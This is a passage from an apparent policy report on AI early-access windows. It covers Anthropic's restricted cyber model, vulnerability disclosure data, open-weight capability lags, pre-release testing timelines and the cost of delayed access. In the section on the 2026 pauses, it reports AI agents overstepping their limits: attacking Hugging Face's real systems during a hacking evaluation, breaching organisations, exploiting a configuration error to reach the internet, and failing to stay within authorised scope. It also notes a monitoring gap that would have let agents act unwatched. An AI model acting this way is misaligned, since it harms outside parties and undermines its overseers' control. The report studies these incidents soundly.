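| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired, though most were still well within the usual 90-day deadline. A severe flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product based on the weaker, public Claude Opus 4.7 repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An early-access period long enough for Microsoft may therefore be too short for a volunteer project, and paying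 people to check and repair flaws may help such a project more than extra months of access.

Anthropic's partners said they had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by the same date. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra published flaws a month across all 13 firms, so most of the partners' findings were probably still secret. Some may never appear in the register. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe, but Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare flaw for April or May. Neither Anthropic nor Mosk observed whether users installed the released fixes.

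### Outside researchers went elsewhere

Many large companies pay outside researchers for each flaw they report. After the launch, these researchers competed with the companies' own staff, who had a better AI model. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found flaws in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. He estimates that researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese firms. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

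The change was small for a typical researcher. Those who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing firms' software reported about one fewer flaw in that software every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch, because the number of reports these researchers made on Glasswing software was already gradually falling in 2025.

Glasswing firms received more outside help, even though established researchers moved away from them. The average firm went from 18 outside reports a month to 54, mostly because of researchers who had not appeared in the 2024 data. Companies without access to Mythos Preview may have benefited from the established researchers' attention, which partly answers the objection that the project helped only its members.

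### Attacks did not rise, but they did not clearly fall

Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, so doubling the number of published flaws could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication, including those they were already exploiting. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the one-month share fell by less, and the fall could be due to chance, but the share exploited within three months fell by 1.2 points from 1.9 per cent.

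Both before and after the launch, Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The total number of flaws they published rose from about 340 a month to about 670 in April and May, so the exploited share fell from 1.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent. The share fell mostly because the firms published more flaws that attackers were not using.

If defenders are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) should eventually become less common. The number at Glasswing firms stayed at about four a month. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so a benefit could take longer to appear. The numbers are also small, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

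Attackers did get more material to work with. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with a published, working demonstration of an attack rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers may not have had time to use more of these flaws. That could change if they had an AI model as good as Mythos Preview, which they lacked in this period.

### Other counts, and the role of money

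Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account of two rounds of scanning its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. The "zero-days" in the title were flaws Mozilla had not known about, not flaws already under attack.

The software and the team were the same in both rounds, so differences between companies cannot explain the twelvefold increase. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. On the other hand, it had fixed the 22 earlier flaws by then, which should have left slightly fewer to find.

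The research organisation Epoch AI counts severe flaws at 21 major software and hardware organisations, including most of the launch partners. Its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June total at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest month before the announcement. Epoch later raised the June figure to about 1,550 and the earlier record from 440 to 490, which reduced the increase to a little over threefold. July reached about 2,500, five times the old record. The count confirms that the rise was large, but it uses the same public register as Mosk, so it has the same gaps, and it has no comparison group.

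Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that money may explain part of the increase. Anthropic gave its partners credits as well as a better model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as extensively. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily inspected program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

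Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It also concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Mythos Preview may have helped mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves staff time. If much of the benefit came from the credits, a government could get some of it by paying defenders to run public models, without keeping the best model from anyone.

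### Did the benefit grow or fade?

A long access window is more useful if defenders keep finding flaws than if they find nearly all of them in the first few weeks. Mosk's monthly estimates compare the Glasswing firms with the Chinese firms, with February 2026 as the starting point. The dates in the table apply to the launch partners.

| Months | Difference from February, relative to Chinese firms |
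|---|---|
| October to January | between -38% and +3% |
| March (early use) | +43% |
| April | +27% |
| May | +68% |
| June to September | between +62% and +189% |

The difference generally grew and showed no sign of disappearing by September. The raw count of published flaws at Glasswing firms rose from about 670 a month in April and May to about 1,900 a month from June to September. Microsoft and Google accounted for two-thirds of the later figure. Some partners' counts stopped rising after May. Palo Alto Networks went from 5 flaws a month before the launch to 15 in April and May and then to 14, while the Linux Foundation rose from 9 to 13 and then fell back to about 9.

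These are publication dates, though, and firms often publish a flaw weeks or months after finding it. Under the usual 90-day deadline, a flaw that a partner found in mid-April might not appear until mid-July. Some of the summer's rise must come from searches in the spring. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's testing for it in under three weeks. If that is typical, finding the flaws might take only a short time, while repairing them would take much longer.

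Other things changed during the summer. Mythos 5 arrived in June, and a better model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, so a partner may in effect have had several new windows. VulDB, an independent organisation that registers many flaws in Chinese products, registered far fewer between May and July, which probably made the Glasswing firms' lead look larger. After May, just before most of the growth, Mosk's comparison no longer includes Western firms that could have provided a check.

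Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that the monthly count of severe flaws across the whole register kept rising into the autumn, from 2,926 in March to 5,422 in July and 8,491 in October. The daily rate in the first three weeks of November was about the same as in October. Up to July, the 21 major organisations accounted for roughly four-fifths of the growth. Some companies outside the original group of partners also published many more flaws. At the software maker Oracle, the monthly count rose from 28 before the launch to more than 700 from June to September. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this is due to early access, because Anthropic has not published a full list of who had it.

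Mosk studied only one early-access window, but firms that joined at different dates could provide some evidence about how its length matters. If Anthropic published the names of the organisations that joined in June, researchers could compare them with the April partners and estimate the effect of two extra months of access. The nearest substitute is Mosk's estimate for the 26 large non-Chinese firms after the June expansion. Their disclosures rose by about 34 per cent relative to those of firms barred from the model, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 10 per cent to a doubling, and he does not know which of the 26 had joined.

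## Records of how long leads last and how developers use the time

An access window protects defenders only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, for instance by downloading an open-weight one. The time open-weight models take to match frontier models is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a window can help.

### The open-weight lag on general tests

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale of general ability. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this scale.

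For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and Epoch averages the daily figures. Because the scores contain errors, Epoch also recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older model if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

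The measured lag of open-weight models depends on whether a tie within the margin of error counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind when it came out. But Kimi's margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If Kimi counted as tied with the best models of 2025, its lag at release would be only about two and a half months, measured from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models. Either lag then grows until someone releases a better open-weight model.

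The gap in points supports the longer estimate. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the gap at about 7 points, or six months at the same pace. The choice of method affects the estimate much more than the change from three months to four.

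Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and because leading developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that compares public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and so exaggerate the gap.

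Other estimates fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but the best closed model was well ahead of both. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag of open models at four to eight months, based on external data. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is longer than its open-weight figure partly because American companies such as Meta have published weights too.

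All these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. An access window depends on how long the followers will take to reach today's best model, which nobody can measure in advance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the two. Suppose open-weight models are 8 points behind and gain 10 points a year, while closed models gain 14. Closed models were at the open models' current level about seven months ago, but open models will need almost ten months to reach the closed models' current level.

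### The lag on hacking

General ability is a poor guide to when attackers will have a dangerous tool, so AISI tests hacking separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in mid-2026, gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

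AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. Taking over one of them requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from either poor long-range planning or poor hacking. The networks also had no human defenders.

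Combining both kinds of test, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It warns against assuming that open-weight models will match the next jump as quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved on their predecessors by some of the largest margins AISI has recorded, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models that came before them.

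Later results suggest the lag has stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on cyber tests in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

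| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, near-ties count as caught up | Best available, Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3 |
| Same | Best available, Jan to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch's general index, higher score required | Best available, Jan to May 2026 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | nearly 7 |
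| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Landolt and colleagues calculated that the longer access window for Mythos Preview was 168 days, or about five and a half months. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, attackers would still lack an equal one when the window closed, but with a four-month lag they would have one for about the last six weeks.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents at advertised prices. An attacker with a slightly weaker model can therefore afford many more attempts. Despite a lag of half a year, the public had a model that could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could do this for about $1,000 per attack.

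### How long a model stays on top

The lead over the nearest rival is much shorter. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay at the top, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay was about seven weeks.

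Those seven weeks are how long one model stays in first place, and its developer's lead can last longer. On Epoch's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro took first place on 5 March and lost it seven weeks later, on 23 April, to GPT-5.5 Pro. Both models are from OpenAI, so the company's lead continued.

The top model can also lead by very little. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page of that researcher's findings, lists September 2026 scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a rate of 14 points a year, Astra's two-point lead amounts to about seven weeks of progress. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead that month depends on what a customer or an attacker wanted to do.

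A developer can be seven weeks ahead of its closest competitor but six months ahead of open-weight models. Defenders may then have months to use its model before open-weight models match it, but the developer will feel pressure to release it within weeks.

### How much distillation shortens a lead

Distillation helps followers most where they are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation may let a follower reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power. That saving would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but probably not remove it.

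DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a method called distillation. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5. Distillation can make a model look close to the frontier on some tests while it remains far behind on others. This may be one reason public tests understate how far models lag behind the frontier.

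A follower needs little data to distill a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But models that reason through long problems usually also need to learn by trial and error, which distillation cannot replace.

Followers also gain just from learning that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch doubts that this closes much of the gap, because leading developers can also copy ideas from followers.

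None of these estimates shows how many months distillation takes off the lag. Chinese developers' troubles in late 2026, described earlier, suggest that distillation matters, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic has since strengthened its defences against it. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether those defences are the cause, because the American limits on overseas computing took effect in the same month.

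### Models that stay inside the company

Indexes of released models don't cover the time before release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation, is a rare account of work inside a developer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training an unreleased "Model 3" in August or September and "Model 4" in September or October.

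thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a variant of Model 3. Anthropic therefore had the model to itself, apart from outside testers, for between one and three and a half months. Anthropic also kept working on the model, since the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the one on sale. By the time customers got Mythos 5.2, Anthropic already had Model 4. Its lead over what the public could use was longer than release dates suggest, though the same may be true of its rivals.

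Anthropic used these unreleased models to build better ones. Employees with access to its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. METR measured a more modest speedup. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI.

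This is the clearest evidence of how a developer uses exclusive access, and it suggests faster development. It does not show that Anthropic neglected safety, because some of the staff time may have gone into safety research. But a longer period of developer-only use could extend a lead by speeding up work on the next model, leaving less time to understand each model.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from such a review. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's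 work harder to check.

### How long outside testers get

Developers publish more about how much time they give outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from evaluators and from system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. The list also omits models for which nobody published a duration.

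Where possible, the table lists the date testers got access separately from the time they spent testing. The release dates of GPT-5.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Epoch's data.

| Model | Released | Start of outside access before release | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 7 months (start of recruitment) | not stated |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months | not stated |
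| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 15 days | 12 days (METR) |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 9 days | 6 days (METR) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | not stated | mostly one week (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | not stated | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | not stated | 15 days or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 days | three weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 7 days | under a week (AISI) |
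| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 11 days | 8 days (AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 days (Apollo Research) | 3 working days (AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days | 8 days (SecureBio) |

Outside testing of o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR's report. The seven-month figure for GPT-4 counts from when OpenAI began recruiting experts, some of whom may have started much later. Even so, outside testing seems to have shortened from months to weeks by the end of 2024. It has not shortened steadily since then, as METR had longer with GPT-5 than with the previous winter's models.

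In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, after allowing months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

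Automation can explain some of the reduction. A computer can put a fixed set of questions to each new model overnight. Automation helps less when a new model behaves in ways that existing tests were not designed to detect. When Anthropic was preparing Opus 4.6, the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that it would need significant time to develop suitable experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

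Most of these periods appear too short by two published standards. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release but tested it for about 15. AISI had three business days with Opus 4.6.

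Twenty business days is four weeks, more than half of the seven weeks a typical leading model stays on top. That gives a developer a strong commercial reason to cut testing short. But four weeks is only about a sixth of the six-month open-weight lag, so defenders would lose little of their head start while testers finished.

Developers also need time between the end of testing and release to act on what testers find. METR finished testing the o1 models three days before release and gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before release. A developer that gets serious findings three days before release can delay the release or add a filter, but it has little time to retrain the model.

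Besides outside testing, developers run their own tests during training and can keep running them after release. Some evaluators are starting to work inside companies for longer. METR's review of Anthropic took more than twice as long as the 20-business-day standard, although it examined the pace of research and not a single release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* names AISI, METR and Frontier Design as pre-release testers of Fable 5.2 but does not give the length of their testing.

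### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning resembles that behind models of a race in which the leader can be careful only if nobody is close behind.

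Whether a developer has a significant lead depends on the definition. Judging by time at the top of Epoch's index, no model since GPT-4 would qualify if the threshold were six months ahead of the nearest rival, but about half would if it were seven weeks. A company that wants to keep going can usually find a measure on which it is behind. Anthropic also has to judge its position without knowing what its rivals have yet to release. In August 2026 its public models compared well with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in-house.

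OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

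Occasions to use this clause could arise quite often. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. It is debatable whether such a model changes the risk enough to justify weaker safeguards on other models, since a stronger closed model with weak safeguards would still give attackers help they could not get from Kimi.

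Under either rule, a developer facing close competition may do less for safety than one with a secure lead. A lead does not necessarily make a developer more cautious, however. Anthropic's rule removes an obligation to pause when the company has no significant lead, but a company with a lead could still decide its safeguards are good enough.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on their models between July and September 2026. These decisions are a better basis for judging the rules than the rules' wording.

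| Decision | Length | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its reinforcement learning, training by trial and error | two weeks, announced 18 August | its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | several weeks for the training, reported 31 August | its models breached three organisations during tests |
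| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its best models | 11 days, to 1 October | a research model got limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | indefinite, reported 28 September | in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

In the July incident, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it strengthened its controls.

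OpenAI paused training in September, within about a day of a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. It reported finding no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

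One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they published a new version only after OpenAI told them. OpenAI lost 11 days of training, and the resulting repairs also protected other companies.

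The repairs probably did not fully solve the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes.

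OpenAI was also under outside pressure in September. Eight days before the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The call may have made a pause easier to defend to investors and staff. But OpenAI paused after the incident, not when it endorsed the call, and resumed once it had made repairs.

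OpenAI also had a small lead at the time. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead on Epoch's index, equivalent to about seven weeks, and the 11-day pause used up roughly a fifth of that. The lead may have made the decision to pause easier, but it can't explain the timing, because OpenAI had been ahead for weeks before it paused.

The August pauses also fit this explanation, but less well, because each company had more than one reason to act. OpenAI had learned in July that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it also suspected that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments, so it gave up less than it would have by stopping completely. A lead could have influenced how much each company was willing to give up, but both acted after their models had got into other people's systems.

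Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI the most of the four decisions, because it gave up a planned product. The reported reason was a failed internal test, which suggests that pre-release testing can still stop a release under competition. But after a summer of break-ins, a model that ignores limits could also hurt OpenAI's reputation and sales, and that concern could have led to the same decision. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on several tests. On one demanding programming test, it scored 69.9 per cent to Astra's 65.5. If OpenAI knew that a rival was close, it accepted the risk of being overtaken.

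In the June suspension of Fable 5, the government acted after learning of a way around the model's safeguards, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its decision did not depend on how far ahead Anthropic was.

Incidents therefore explain the 2026 pauses better than leads do. But the evidence is limited to four decisions by two companies in three months, and companies that had incidents without pausing might never have disclosed them.

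### No record of safety spending

Developers do not publish comparable figures for safety spending over time, so nobody can check whether it rises when a developer's lead grows. The number of days of outside testing is a weak substitute. Fifty people testing for a week may do more than two people testing for a month, and the count excludes the developer's own work.

Longer leads also do not consistently go with longer testing. GPT-4 had the longest stay at the top and apparently the longest period of outside testing. But METR had only 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview, and the full o1 that followed had the second-longest stay. Developers choose a testing period before they know how long their lead will last, so any effect on testing would come from the lead they expect, which they seldom reveal.

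Longer testing can make a lead look shorter when the lead is measured from public releases. By that measure, the invented developer at the start of this report led by two months, but it would have led by six if it had begun selling its model in February instead of June. A comparison across developers could therefore show short leads for careful companies because they tested for longer.

An unusually powerful model can bring both a long lead and extra precautions, so researchers might wrongly conclude that the lead made the precautions possible. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which also made the model hard for rivals to match. To tell whether a lead led to more precautions, researchers would need each developer's spending on safety, its estimates of its rivals' progress and the completion dates of its unreleased models. METR's access to Anthropic's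 internal data suggests that outside evaluators could collect such figures, if developers let them publish the results.

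## What delay costs and who bears it

While a developer or its testers spend four more weeks on a new model, everyone else goes without whatever it would have added. They lose much less than the whole value of AI, because they can still use the models already on sale.

### Estimating the loss

The cost of an access window to the people outside it is roughly

C = N·g·m·a,

where N is the number of people who could use the new model, g is what each would gain per month from having it instead of the best one available, m is the number of months they wait, and a is the share who would have adopted it at once.

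Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) provide a starting point for estimating what delay costs American consumers. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, they asked AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

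Consumers would lose a quarter of that sum, $43 billion, if every AI tool disappeared for three months. To estimate the cost of withholding one new model, we need g, which the survey did not measure. The average monthly value per user rose by $26.50 between July 2025 and March 2026. We assume that better models caused the whole rise and that one new model is worth half of it, or $13.25 a month. A three-month delay would then cost users about $4.6 billion if all 115 million would have adopted the model at once, or about $460 million if only a tenth would have.

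The $13.25 may well be too high, because people also learned to use the tools better over those eight months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that the average user could switch without losing much. In *What is generative AI worth?*, an update from the same team, Nguyen puts the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users. The value per user fell slightly even though developers had released stronger models, so a few months of progress may be worth almost nothing to the average consumer.

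However, a minority of users get most of the value from AI. Half of those surveyed in March would have given it up for a month for about $11.40, but 12 per cent would not have done so for $500. Those people would probably also be the first to try a new model. If the 10 per cent of users who adopt it immediately gain five times the average, the three-month loss is $2.3 billion instead of $460 million. The survey also leaves out companies' profits, users in other countries and any research that the model would have sped up. These omissions matter more than anything the survey measures if the model's main use is finding software flaws.

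### When organisations adopt slowly

Defenders of a short wait reply that most organisations would not have used the model straight away. Abrol argues in *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry* that banks should worry less about when they get access than about whether they will be ready to use it safely. A bank may need months to approve, test and install a single fix. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, says in Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that most institutions have nothing in place to deal with the number of flaws the model finds.

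How much this reduces the cost depends on what organisations can do while they wait. The table uses the $13.25 gain and a three-month window, and assumes that a better model replaces the new one 12 months after its developer finished it.

| How quickly users adopt | Loss if they can prepare during the wait | Loss if they can only start at release |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
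| Evenly over 12 months | $0.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Evenly over 36 months | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion |

In the middle column, companies can prepare during the three-month window before release. A company that needs six months to train staff and approve a new tool does half of that work in the window and starts using the model on the same date as it would have without the delay. Only early adopters lose anything. In the right-hand column, companies can't prepare without the model, so they all start three months late. They lose months at the end of the model's life, when most users would have had it, so slow adoption reduces the loss much less than in the middle column.

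Real organisations fall in between. A bank without Mythos Preview could still speed up its repairs, list the software it depends on and practise with weaker models. Anthropic published advice for companies without access and offered a weaker scanning product more widely, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). But a bank can't find out how many false alarms a model raises in the bank's code until it has the model. A developer can therefore help reduce the harm of a wait by publishing test results, prices and technical requirements early.

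### Who was left waiting

The best-documented complaints about Project Glasswing came from banks. Two weeks after the launch, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed that they had Mythos Preview. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that did, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage. Deutsche Bank also lacked access, but its chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that although everyone was trying to get in, he thought it right to limit access for the time being.

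Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 1 May, "Banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Kutler and Weldon report that at the end of May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks had still not worked out access. He argued that cyber risk spreads too easily between banks for each country to have its own approach. If so, excluding a bank in London also creates risk for banks in New York that have the model, because they exchange payments with the London bank and may rely on the same suppliers.

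Smaller American banks faced obstacles besides Anthropic's list. Reuters' sources said the model cost too much for them and that they lacked the processing power to use it. It was five times the price of Anthropic's best public model, so many of them might not have bought it even if they had been allowed to. The large banks shared some of what they found, which helps a small bank that uses the same commercial software but does little for code that only the small bank runs.

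None of these reports quantifies what the excluded banks lost or identifies a break-in that earlier access would have prevented. Regulators may not be able to quantify the losses either. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities, in which only 24 per cent collected data on how their industry was adopting AI and another 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years.

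Many open-source maintainers learn about flaws in their software from Anthropic's scans, without having the model themselves. But volunteers outside the programme don't have the model's help in checking those reports and writing the repairs, which is where the backlog described earlier built up. Independent security researchers were also excluded, and Mosk's data suggest that some of them turned to other companies' software, so part of their loss benefited someone else.

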